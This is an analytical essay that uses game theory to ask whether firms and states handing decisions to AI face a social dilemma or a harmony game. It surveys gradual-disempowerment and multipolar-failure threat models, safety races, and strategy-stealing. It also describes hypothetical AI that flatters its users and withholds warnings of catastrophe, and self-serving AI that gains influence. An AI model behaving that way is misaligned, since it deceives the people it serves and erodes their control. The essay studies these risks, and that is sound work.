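# Competitive delegation to AI: social dilemma or harmony game?

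## What the two sides disagree about

Competitive delegation to AI occurs when competitors, such as firms in one market or states in an arms race, hand decisions over to AI systems. To discuss whether this ends well, writers often use the language of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Suppose two insurers sell the same policies to the same customers, and each has AI agents that can read, decide and pay claims. Each firm's managers must choose whether to let the agents do this alone or have an employee review every decision before any money is paid. Review catches mistakes, but it adds wages and takes time, so a firm that drops it can pay claims faster and charge less.

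*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) defines delegation as one party charging another with fulfilling its goals, which works only if the other party has some discretion. Each insurer is a delegator, meaning a person, firm or state that hands decisions to an AI system acting on its behalf (economists say "principal"). Full delegation means letting the agents decide and pay without human review, while restraint means keeping the employee in the process or giving the agents fewer decisions to make.

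An AI system is aligned if it does what its own delegator wants. If an insurer wants to refuse doubtful claims, its aligned agent will refuse them even if the claimants object. Alignment also doesn't ensure that several systems work well together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates problems of control, where an agent fails to act on its delegator's preferences, from problems of cooperation, where the agents serve their delegators but still work badly together. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it alone and 3 to each car if both take it. The seafront road is worth 2 to a car that has it alone and 0 to each if both take it. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each, although they would average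 4 if they took turns. If the passengers value the roads as the cars do, this congestion happens even though both cars are perfectly aligned.

One side sees competitive delegation to AI as a social dilemma, a situation in which individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off than another available outcome. On this view, each rival gains by delegating, but all of them lose when they all do it. In the version called gradual disempowerment, the losses add up until people have little influence over their own institutions.

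Those who see a harmony game argue that aligned AI benefits everyone, and that when a system fails, the harm falls on the party that delegated to it. Each party's own interest then leads it to delegate about as much as is good for everyone.

### Four payoffs, five games

If each insurer has only two options, and the firms are alike, four numbers describe everything that can happen to either of them:

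| | The rival shows restraint | The rival delegates fully |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm shows restraint** | R | S |
| **The firm delegates fully** | T | P |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. They come from a literature that labels one option "cooperate" and the other "defect". Models of AI races usually apply "defect" to the faster, less careful option, which for the insurers is full delegation.

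When the firms choose only once, the outcome depends mostly on the order of the four profits. The next table puts the same profits (0, 1, 3 and 4, say in millions) in five different orders.

| Game | Order | T | R | P | S | How the two firms behave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both drop review whatever they expect of each other, and earn 1 where they could have earned 3. |
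| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Each keeps review if it trusts the rival to keep it, and otherwise drops it. |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Each wants to be the only one without review, but keeps it if sure that the rival has dropped it. |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Both drop review whatever they expect, and earn more than if both had kept it. |
| Harmony game | R > T > S > P | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Both keep review whatever they expect, and get the best result there is. |

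*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) retells the stories behind three of the games' names. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects, and each does better by informing on the other, though both would get light sentences if both kept quiet. In the stag hunt, hunters surround a stag, which escapes if one of them runs after a rabbit. In chicken, two drivers head toward each other in the middle of the road, and the one who swerves loses face.

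In the stag hunt and chicken, but not in the other three games, an insurer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose an insurer believes its rival will keep review with probability q. With the stag hunt payoffs, keeping review earns 4q on average and dropping it earns 3q + (1 − q), so keeping review is better when q is above one half. In chicken, believing that the rival will probably keep review is instead a reason to drop it. A public promise by one firm to keep its reviewers would therefore encourage its rival to keep review in a stag hunt but to drop it in chicken.

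The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken are the three social dilemmas in the table. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) gives the conditions they share, which can be applied to the insurers. Both firms prefer mutual restraint to mutual delegation (R > P). Each prefers the other to show restraint, whatever it does itself (R > S and T > P). Their combined payoff is higher when both show restraint than when only one does (2R > T + S). Each also has a reason to delegate, either to get ahead of a rival that shows restraint (T > R) or to avoid falling behind one that delegates (P > S). Deadlock fails the first condition, R > P. The harmony game in the table meets every condition except the last, because neither firm has a reason to delegate.

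### Deadlock with the labels exchanged

In the deadlock row, full delegation is each firm's better choice whatever the rival does, and each firm earns 3 if both delegate fully but only 1 if both show restraint. Calling full delegation "cooperate" and restraint "defect" swaps T with S and R with P, so T > P > R > S becomes S > R > P > T, but no profit changes. The game is then a harmony game in the broad sense, because "cooperation" is each firm's better choice whatever the rival does, and mutual "cooperation" is better for both than mutual "defection". The essay *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the two moves nonsense names, Krump and Flitz, and notes that reversing the whole order of payoffs only swaps the names.

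Still, the names influence what people conclude. Oye treats deadlock as conflict, writing that if the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer an arms race to arms control, conflict is inevitable. Yet he calls defection in such cases "nominal", which concedes that the analyst chooses the label. *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls mutual defection "a perfectly fine outcome" when it leaves both players better off than mutual cooperation would. Two writers on the insurers could disagree in the same way while agreeing on every number, if one started by calling unreviewed payment a defection and the other by calling it faster service.

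Some rivalry remains after the labels are exchanged. *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012) reserves the name harmony for games in which R is the highest payoff. A relabelled deadlock does not qualify, because each insurer would still most like to be the only one that delegates. Each therefore has a reason to want its rival held back, perhaps by a regulator, but no reason to hold itself back. Delegation by both can also lower their combined payoff. If delegating alone paid 8 instead of 4, one delegating firm and one careful firm would earn 8 between them, compared with 6 when both delegate. *Classifying games like the Prisoner's Dilemma* puts such cases in a family it calls the Abundant Commons, and the two cars on the motorway also belong there.

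Oye advises anyone who sees conflict to consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest, and anyone who sees cooperation to consider harmony before admiring how the parties resisted temptation. This advice is hard to follow because the insurers drop review in both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock. The two games differ only in whether the firms do better when both drop review (P) or when both keep it (R), and nobody observes R once both firms have delegated.

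Researchers classify the same situation as different games. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) interprets the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, and disputes that racing benefits the racer at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman, and also Young, classify the race as a trust dilemma (another name for the stag hunt), arguing that racing maximises the danger of great-power war and loss of control. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. One of its prisoner's dilemmas involves two states that each choose whether to build drones that kill without human confirmation.

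### What the payoffs leave open

Some of this variety comes from disagreement about facts, but much of it seems to come from three choices that people make before they write down any payoffs. People arguing about delegation often fail to distinguish these choices from one another.

One disagreement is over whether the careful option is using no AI at all or using AI with a human check. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation games, offered people an AI advisor whose proposals they could edit, an AI coach that gave feedback, and an AI delegate that acted for them. When the delegate was available, people who didn't use it had a higher average surplus (0.218) than those who did (0.201), although delegation was the most efficient arrangement for the group. The study calls this a "social dilemma of adoption" in which people delegate too little, whereas the usual worry is that they delegate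 too much. It also warns that giving up control to the delegate weakens the social feedback that sustains cooperation over longer periods, and describes being able to edit the advisor's proposals as a possible safety buffer.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which delegating to autonomous agents raised cooperation, apparently because it committed people in advance and stopped them from changing course during the game. The paper does not settle whether delegation does more good or harm overall. For the insurers, moving from no AI to AI with review could be a harmony game while moving from AI with review to AI without it is a prisoner's dilemma, so we can infer little about the gains from removing the reviewer from evidence about the gains from adopting AI.

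The two sides also disagree about whose welfare counts. The two suspects do well if both stay silent, but their payoffs leave out the public, which would like a conviction. Sourbut and colleagues measure welfare as the average over the delegators, and most two-player models are similarly narrow. Counting outsiders who are affected by the delegation can reverse the conclusion in either direction. In the deadlock above, mutual delegation raises the insurers' joint profit from 2 to 6. If unreviewed errors cost policyholders 5, society is worse off by 1 even though both firms gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual delegation cuts joint profit from 6 to 2. If competition also passes 5 to policyholders in lower premiums, society gains 1 while both firms lose. Counting outsiders doesn't change the firms' behaviour, because the firms' own payoffs (T, R, P and S) stay the same.

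Whether payoffs are counted for a single round or over repeated rounds can also change the game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development, which resembles the choice between restraint and full delegation. In a single round the payoffs are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, a deadlock in which both players earn more from mutual Unsafe than from mutual Safe. But every Unsafe choice adds to a player's risk of a setback at the end. Over the whole race, steady mutual Safe play is worth 59 to each player, while steady mutual Unsafe play is worth 68 multiplied by one minus the maximum risk. Mutual Unsafe is therefore better for both only if the maximum risk is below roughly 13%. It is worth about 61 to each player at a maximum risk of 10%, and about 27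 at 60%.

Restraint may also be in each person's own interest over the long run. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models an economy of two people and an AI agent with a single unit of wealth between them. Buying from the AI gives a person the better immediate reward, but the AI then spends the money only on itself, so none of it comes back. The two people do better in the long run by buying from each other. Each has a selfish reason to do this, so they face no social dilemma.

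Repetition works differently, by letting each side respond to what the other did last time. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts* points out that a repeated game has different possible actions and payoffs from the single game inside it. In the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, suppose there is an 80% chance each year that the rivalry continues for another year, and each firm chooses between dropping review for good and keeping it until its rival drops it. If both firms keep review, each expects a total payoff of 15. If only one drops it at the start, that firm expects 8 and its rival expects 4. If both drop it at the start, each expects 5. The order is now R > T > P > S, which makes the game a stag hunt, and careful firms can stay careful out of self-interest, provided that each can find out when the other has dropped review.

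## The case that it is a social dilemma

Two insurers can keep each other careful if each would notice when the other dropped review. Those who see delegation as a social dilemma mostly have in mind much larger groups, where nobody can watch everyone else and one member's restraint hardly changes the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They expect that decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who give in will displace those who resist.

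### The steps to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because institutions need people. Firms need workers, whose wages let them buy what firms sell. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on police who might refuse an order.

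AI could take over much of this work, and competition is one reason to let it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to eventually make better and faster decisions than people. Firms with strict human oversight would then fall behind, and might become unable to compete. Countries that rely on people for defence or economic planning would also lose ground. Even a monopolist would have reasons to use AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for their workers but mostly not for AI. A government may also prefer AI because officials can build up power of their own or object to orders.

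Once an institution can do without people, it has less reason to serve them. The main evidence for this step is the rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens, and can therefore be less responsive to them. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits might behave similarly, even without rivals. According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition has helped people in the past, because states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If states no longer needed those workers and soldiers, educating and enfranchising people would no longer help a state win.

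AI may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively. Recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive, and more capable systems could search for human weaknesses more efficiently. Losses of human influence also reinforce one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes, and firms that profit from AI could do the same. Remedies can backfire too. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on it when it no longer needs their contributions.

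Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, through investments or state payments, but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and other necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The table shows what each step requires.

| Step | Does it need competition? | Does it need misaligned AI? |
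|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | No | No |
| Firms and states replace people with AI | No, though competition speeds it up | No |
| Those who keep people in charge lose to those who don't | Yes | No |
| Institutions that no longer need people stop serving them | No | No |
| AI follows harmful incentives more effectively | No | No |
| Losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another | No | No |
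| People stay rich but lose their influence | No | No |
| People cannot obtain necessities | Yes, for scarce resources | Apparently yes, or AI without an owner, if everyone is to lose |

Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that the drift can occur while each AI system follows its own instructions. The last row is harder to reconcile with this claim. If every AI system worked faithfully for some person, that person would still decide how to use what it earned, and only people who owned no AI would be in need. For everyone to lose, some AI systems must use land and energy for purposes that no person chose.

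The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adds a premise to fill this gap. He expects owners to give up direct control of their AI systems because autonomous systems are more efficient, and expects those who keep control to lose to those who give it up. On his account, this can happen even if the AI is not misaligned and does not disobey instructions, rebel or collude with other AI. Once its owner has given up direct control, however, it is no longer clear whom the AI serves. Critics reply that an aligned AI would help its owner avoid such traps.

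### Who loses when everyone delegates

Gradual disempowerment is a social dilemma among the delegators only if they themselves end up worse off. Suppose each of 1,000 firms can earn 3 more by removing people from its decisions, but each firm that does so makes the owners of every firm lose influence they value at 0.01. A firm that does this alone gains 2.99. If all of them do it, each gains 3 and loses 10, a net loss of 7. A firm that refuses while the other 999 go ahead loses 9.99, so refusing is never in its own interest.

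If the lost influence had belonged only to workers, each firm would have gained 3. The game among the firms would be a deadlock, and the harm would be a spillover onto outsiders. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as lost wages and weaker unions, fits this case better. They think owners lose as well because markets may become too fast and complex for any person to take part in. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. However, those entrepreneurs were people, so the example shows only that one group of owners can lose to another, not that all owners can lose together.

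The argument for a dilemma is more direct between countries. Limits on AI often sacrifice something valuable, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. If only some countries accept limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. Each government might then prefer limits everywhere to limits nowhere, yet be afraid to adopt them alone. Kulveit and colleagues quote a general rule from MacInnes and co-authors, who studied competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

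### Processes that no single actor controls

AI researcher Andrew Critch made a related argument in March 2021. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause. Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process". His most obvious examples are wars and economies. If one insurer keeps its reviewers and loses its customers to faster firms, unreviewed payment spreads anyway, so persuading or replacing any one manager would make little difference.

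Critch and Stuart Russell later described a "production web", which Kulveit and colleagues quote as an early version of their scenario. Companies automate to work faster and prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster. Eventually the automated companies can supply one another and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. People see this happening but cannot agree on when and how much to slow it down.

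As delegation spreads, a firm that holds back loses more business because of the preference for automated partners. Suppose a repair shop has an employee approve every estimate. The shop loses little while most insurers also rely on employees, but it loses most of its work once insurers' AI agents expect an answer within seconds. If this were the only pressure, the choice would resemble a stag hunt, because a firm would have little reason to automate until others did. But a firm also gains from working faster internally, whether or not others automate. If that gain is large enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

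In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This estimate is a personal judgement and does not follow from the idea of an agent-agnostic process. Critch allows that such processes could bring great benefits as well as threats. Even if nobody can stop such a process, it is a social dilemma only if the participants would prefer to stop it.

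### Why firms may choose less safety than they want

The companies that build AI may face a similar problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, distinguishes two reasons why a company might spend too little on safety. One is that others bear part of the harm. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its buyers, so its maker may spend less on safety than society would want. The other is competition, which can push companies below the level of safety they themselves would prefer.

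Suppose several companies are building similar systems and each wants to finish first. One cuts its spending on testing to go faster. Its rivals now expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. They end up in roughly the same positions as if no one had made cuts, but all of their systems are riskier. In the worst case, even the winner gains little from winning.

Askell and colleagues give a condition for when a company should keep investing in safety. In the letters used for the insurers, with p as the probability that the rival also takes care, the condition is:

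pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Care becomes more attractive if the company trusts its rival more (higher p), gains more when both take care (higher R), loses less when it alone takes care (higher S), or gains less from cutting safety, whether alone or with its rival (lower T or P). In the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, full delegation scores 1 more than keeping review at every level of trust, so building trust cannot solve the problem by itself. A penalty above 1 for dropping review would solve it. Askell and colleagues think something similar keeps drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety, because customers, courts and regulators make unsafe products expensive for their sellers.

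They acknowledge that they are assuming an advantage to being first, and that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research. They describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and call it an open question whether an AI race would create a collective action problem. They also note that some collective action problems among companies, such as price wars, are good for everyone else.

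The argument applies only in part to delegation. Dropping human review to serve customers faster resembles dropping tests to release a product sooner. But an insurer can restore review next month if errors mount, while a company that loses a patent race can't run it again. Askell and colleagues also allow for a race with no end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another, and this is closer to the insurers' position. Even then, the argument holds only if an insurer that is a month late loses something it can't easily win back.

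### Checking or accepting what an AI produces

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) considers individual users of chatbots and similar tools rather than companies. Each user can follow one of five strategies, listed here from least scrutiny to most reflection.

| Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Instrumental delegation | Accepts the output by default, with little or no checking unless an error stands out |
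| Selective offloading | Accepts output when little is at stake, and checks it or thinks harder when more is |
| Supervisory verification | Checks facts, sources and consistency before using the output |
| Collaborative synthesis | Sets the goals and limits, then refines the AI's suggestions over several rounds |
| Reflective augmentation | Looks for objections, and adopts a conclusion only after working out the reasons personally |

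Users switch strategies as their trust in the AI, the number of errors they have noticed and the effort of checking change with each use. Hila expects those who mainly want to produce a lot to settle on instrumental delegation, because fluent, confident output hides the errors that might have changed their minds. Users who want to understand a subject tend to delegate where it seems safe, and distrustful users keep checking important results. AI companies may make users more inclined to accept output unchecked, because they can often increase usage more by making output seem trustworthy than by making it easy to verify. Hila bases these paths on a judgement of what is plausible, not on user data.

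To move from individuals to society, Hila reduces the five strategies to two. A responsible user delegates selectively and verifies when necessary, while a delegative user maximises output and accepts whatever works well enough. The payoff table has the same form as the insurers', with responsible use replacing restraint and delegative use replacing full delegation.

Hila then assumes that T > R > P > S, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. No experiment or survey supplies the payoffs. Hila instead justifies the order with the free-rider problem that the economist Mancur Olson described: everyone benefits from reliable information, but each person's checking takes time and adds little to the total. This is plausible for someone who writes reports for strangers, but much less so for someone asking about the dose of their own medicine, who has good reason to check regardless of what other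 people do.

For small groups, such as a school project or a start-up, Hila assumes a different game. Members choose whether to disclose their use of AI and document their sources. Each does best when everyone discloses, but prefers not to disclose if the others don't. In the insurers' letters, this is a stag hunt. Members of a small group can talk to each other with little effort and stand to lose a shared product, so Hila expects them to cooperate more easily than a whole society.

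### How users become locked in

Hila's account of lock-in adapts the work of the economist W. Brian Arthur, who showed that an inferior technology can survive because many people already use it. With Q in place of Hila's symbol for quality, the benefit to each user of a path that n people have adopted is:

U(n) = Q(n)/C + rn

Here Q is the quality of the results, C is the effort they require, and r is the advantage gained for each additional person who makes the same choice. Delegation lowers C, which makes it attractive at first. But Hila assumes that Q falls as n rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to evaluate results. In the equation, quality falls from the first user onwards, but according to the accompanying text it may rise at first and fall only beyond a threshold. If the text is right, early experience could mislead people about what happens when everyone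 delegates.

The equation describes only one path, so it isn't enough to show that users are trapped. Suppose the same formula also applies to verification, and let n be the fraction of users on a path. Verified work always has quality 10 and takes 4 units of effort. Unverified work takes 2, but its quality falls from 10 when hardly anyone delegates to 4 when everyone does. The next table gives the benefit to each user for two values of r.

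| | r = 1 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One user delegates while the rest verify (T) | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone verifies (R) | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Everyone delegates (P) | 3 | 7 |
| One user verifies while the rest delegate (S) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When r = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and users will gradually start delegating even if everyone verifies at first. It becomes a stag hunt when r = 5, so a common standard could last without penalties. Hila calls the result of lock-in a prisoner's dilemma, but it resembles a stag hunt more closely the more strongly users are drawn to do what others do.

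The two causes of falling quality also differ in whom they hurt. Undetected errors can spread and harm other people, as a social dilemma requires. A user who stops practising a skill mainly harms their own future work. That may be a short-sighted choice, but it would be one even if nobody else used AI.

Hila doesn't regard lock-in as inevitable. If enough reflective and careful users hold out, they might produce a stable mixture of strategies. Institutions could also require disclosure, audits and documented sources, and punish people who don't comply. Lock-in may even undermine itself if errors become so common that nobody can tell good work from bad.

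### What the position must show

Those who argue that competitive delegation to AI is a prisoner's dilemma must show that each party gains by delegating first (T > R), that all are worse off when everyone delegates than when no one does (R > P), and that the parties can't easily agree to hold back.

| | Private gain from moving first | Joint loss when all move | No cheap way to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
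| Kulveit and colleagues | Argued from the speed and low cost of AI | Argued mainly from the history of states | Argued from pressure across institutions and between countries |
| Critch, with Russell | Argued from faster work and faster deals | Part of the story | Part of the story |
| Askell and colleagues | Presupposed | Argued, given a race to be first | Left open |
| Hila | Presupposed in the order of payoffs, with reasons | Presupposed in the payoffs and the equation, with reasons | Presupposed for large groups without rules |

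Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue for all three, but they do not estimate what a delegator gains or loses. Part of the private gain they describe comes from taxes and rules that apply to workers but not to AI, and a government could change these without any agreement among firms. Mowshowitz argues that restricting the use of AI would be harder than pausing its development, because every firm and person with a use for it would have to comply. Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about agreement, and point to the American nuclear industry, whose own inspection body has worked fairly well with a government regulator behind it.

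## The case that private and social interests coincide

The harmony view rests on two arguments that people often conflate. The first is that nobody who has aligned AI will end up powerless, and the second is that delegators bear the consequences of their own failures. Neither implies the other. For example, an insurer's agent could serve the insurer perfectly while harming policyholders, or serve it badly while harming nobody else.

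### What aligned AI would protect

Tom Davidson, who researches the risks of advanced AI, makes the alignment argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own capital, which AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can add more of them so quickly that those wages may fall to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left.

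Competition also does not force anyone to let AI own property. Davidson argues that an owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the proceeds. This answers part of Mowshowitz's argument that owners who keep direct control will lose to those who give it up, since owners can hand over decisions and keep ownership.

Davidson argues similarly about culture and the state. AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people with money will choose what to consume. Some will fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, as he thinks already happens on TikTok. He expects them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who flourish, though he doesn't consider this argument conclusive. The leaders of governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. He doubts that a few dozen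 people with such advice would compete until they had all lost power, and he expects them to coordinate fairly easily.

He also disputes that handing decisions to AI is a loss, because people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could be better on all three counts. He compares leaving people in charge when such AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If the insurers' agents were aligned and made fewer mistakes than the reviewers, dropping review would benefit the firms and possibly their customers.

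However, this protects only some people. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital, and thinks power could become very concentrated. He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over the rest. He guesses that aligned AI disempowering everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This matters a great deal for the game among the delegators, because they don't all lose, but it is little comfort to someone who lives on wages.

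Davidson sketches a way to include everyone. The state could tax AI, give each person some of the money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly returns. But he agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that states may by then have little reason to do this.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) generalizes the alignment argument. The name comes from a proof that the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins in two-player board games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

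Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applies the idea to influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that a group of people could match anything a misaligned AI with similar resources could do to gain such influence, and would gain about as much. The influence must also be flexible, so that people can use it for whatever they turn out to want.

Suppose ten groups have equal resources. Nine consist of people with aligned AI, and the tenth is an AI that serves only itself. If the tenth finds a better way to make money or win allies, the aligned AI in the other groups can find and use it too. None of them falls behind, so people end up with about nine-tenths of the influence, as they had at the start. They don't have to agree on anything or police one another, which is why the assumption would be so useful if it were true.

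Christiano makes the assumption for the sake of argument and regards making it true as a research goal. He names several ways it could fail. One is that people may care less than an AI does about the distant future. If the nine groups set aside only half of their resources for it while the AI sets aside everything, their share falls from 90% to about 82%. He thinks this would be a one-time loss that wouldn't change how the competition works afterwards. He also worries that people will hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, and that many won't try to solve alignment even once they understand it.

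Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, objected that people make mistakes, and that an AI that defers to a person may be limited by what that person understands or wants at the moment, while an AI with its own goal can plan far ahead without asking anyone. Christiano replied that the person's wish can be as simple as making money and keeping control of it, and that the AI can then work out which resources will be useful. They did not settle how an AI could both respect a person's wishes and correct for that person's errors.

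Copying is also harder if alignment is difficult. One skeptic of gradual disempowerment imagines two AI companies, one that wants people to stay in charge and one that doesn't care. Either may be ahead by up to three months, with every gap equally likely, and whichever is ahead takes everything. If alignment takes almost no extra effort, the careful company's AI can seek power just as hard as its rival's, apart from using a few resources to keep people alive, so the careful company wins about half the time. But if that company must pause for a month to work on alignment, and the work has a 50% chance of success, its chance of winning falls to one in six. It must have been more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance, and the work must succeed. The alignment argument therefore requires alignment to be easy, not just possible.

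Even if people can copy every strategy, they protect only their share of the total, and the total may shrink. In the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, if one firm dropped review, its rival's aligned agent would recommend doing the same. Each firm would keep its half of the market but earn 1 instead of 3. The agents would have to do more than copy, such as negotiate an agreement, to get the firms back to 3. Protecting people's shares also doesn't help those who start with no resources.

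### Whose wishes the AI follows

In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit roughly defines an "aligned" AI as one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He thinks everyone could lose power even if AIs are aligned in this sense, because the delegators will mostly be institutions. His example is the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the king's name. Centuries ago the king had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money, but he now has very little say in either.

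Kulveit sees the same choice for an American government that runs on AI. If the AI serves the state in general, officials may end up approving decisions that nobody in office really made. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee losing control and change the AI's goals. Another reader pointed out that English kings lost their power through war, revolution and the execution of Charles I, so they knew they were losing it. The example shows that an office can survive after losing its power, but it is weak evidence that the officeholder would accept the loss without resisting.

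They also disagree about culture. Davidson treats people's preferences as a check on what AI produces, while Kulveit argues that those preferences come largely from culture. Kulveit says that anonymous accounts with almost no money can influence even Elon Musk's thinking, so wealth doesn't guarantee control over one's own opinions. Davidson replies that people will own the AI systems that produce the culture. That ownership helps the owners more than it helps their audience.

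Davidson then tries to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, researchers know how to make AI truthful, but customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Companies sell what customers want and persuade themselves that their AI is trustworthy. Governments choose AI that justifies whatever they are already doing. When a catastrophe approaches, no AI warns anyone. The few people who insist on truthful AI could keep their share of the world's wealth by copying their rivals' strategies, but that share might be below 1%, and they would be outvoted.

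He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, and that accuracy may carry over to other questions. Employees of AI companies would also want truthful advice for themselves. Whether the AI in this story counts as aligned depends on whether it should give people what they want now or what they would want if they understood the consequences. Davidson's optimism about truthful advisers requires the second kind of AI, but the companies in the story can make more money selling the first.

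### Why the delegator might pay for failures

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the cost argument. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, transforming society over decades while people stay in control. They think aligning AI models plays only a small part in safety, so their argument doesn't depend on aligned AI. It also fits poorly with Davidson's, because he would hand most decisions to aligned AI, whereas they predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI.

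Those who think private and social interests coincide argue that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. A company that deploys it will lose money, customers or its licence, so it will have a reason to improve the AI or use less of it. They expect the market to correct the problem in many cases, and safety regulation to deal with the rest.

Suppose dropping review would save an insurer 3 million a year but cause an extra 5 million in errors. If the insurer pays for all of the errors, it keeps its reviewers, which is also best for society. If better agents reduce the cost of those errors to 2 million, it drops review, and this is again best for society. But if the errors still cost 5 million and the insurer pays only 2 million of that, it drops review and gains 1 million, while society loses 2 million. The cost argument therefore depends on who pays for the errors, and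 it supports delegation in some cases and restraint in others.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that this happens by itself. They call races to the bottom on safety extremely common in history, citing American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants, garment factories and early aviation. Companies in these industries could leave others to bear the costs of poor safety, partly because customers and workers couldn't easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. The races ended once regulation made the companies bear those costs. Governments can do this by setting standards and inspecting companies, making them liable for harm, or requiring labels and certificates so that buyers know what they are getting. This history supports the view that private and social interests can coincide, but in these industries they did so only after governments intervened.

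Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo has been cautious and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. They reach no conclusion about Tesla, which has also been aggressive and was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote. There are few companies, and regulators can revoke a licence at any time, so it is hard to know how much the market alone would have rewarded safety.

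Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in the kind of review that the insurers use. If a person must approve every decision, automation loses much of its value, so either the reviewer starts approving decisions without checking them or the company loses to a less safe competitor. This partly supports the view that delegation is a social dilemma. But Narayanan and Kapoor point to many cheaper forms of control. An insurer could audit a sample of claims, have its agents pass uncertain cases to an employee, and stop all payments automatically if the total looks abnormal. With these methods, a careful firm loses less to a careless one and is less tempted to drop every check.

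### Where harm is hard to trace

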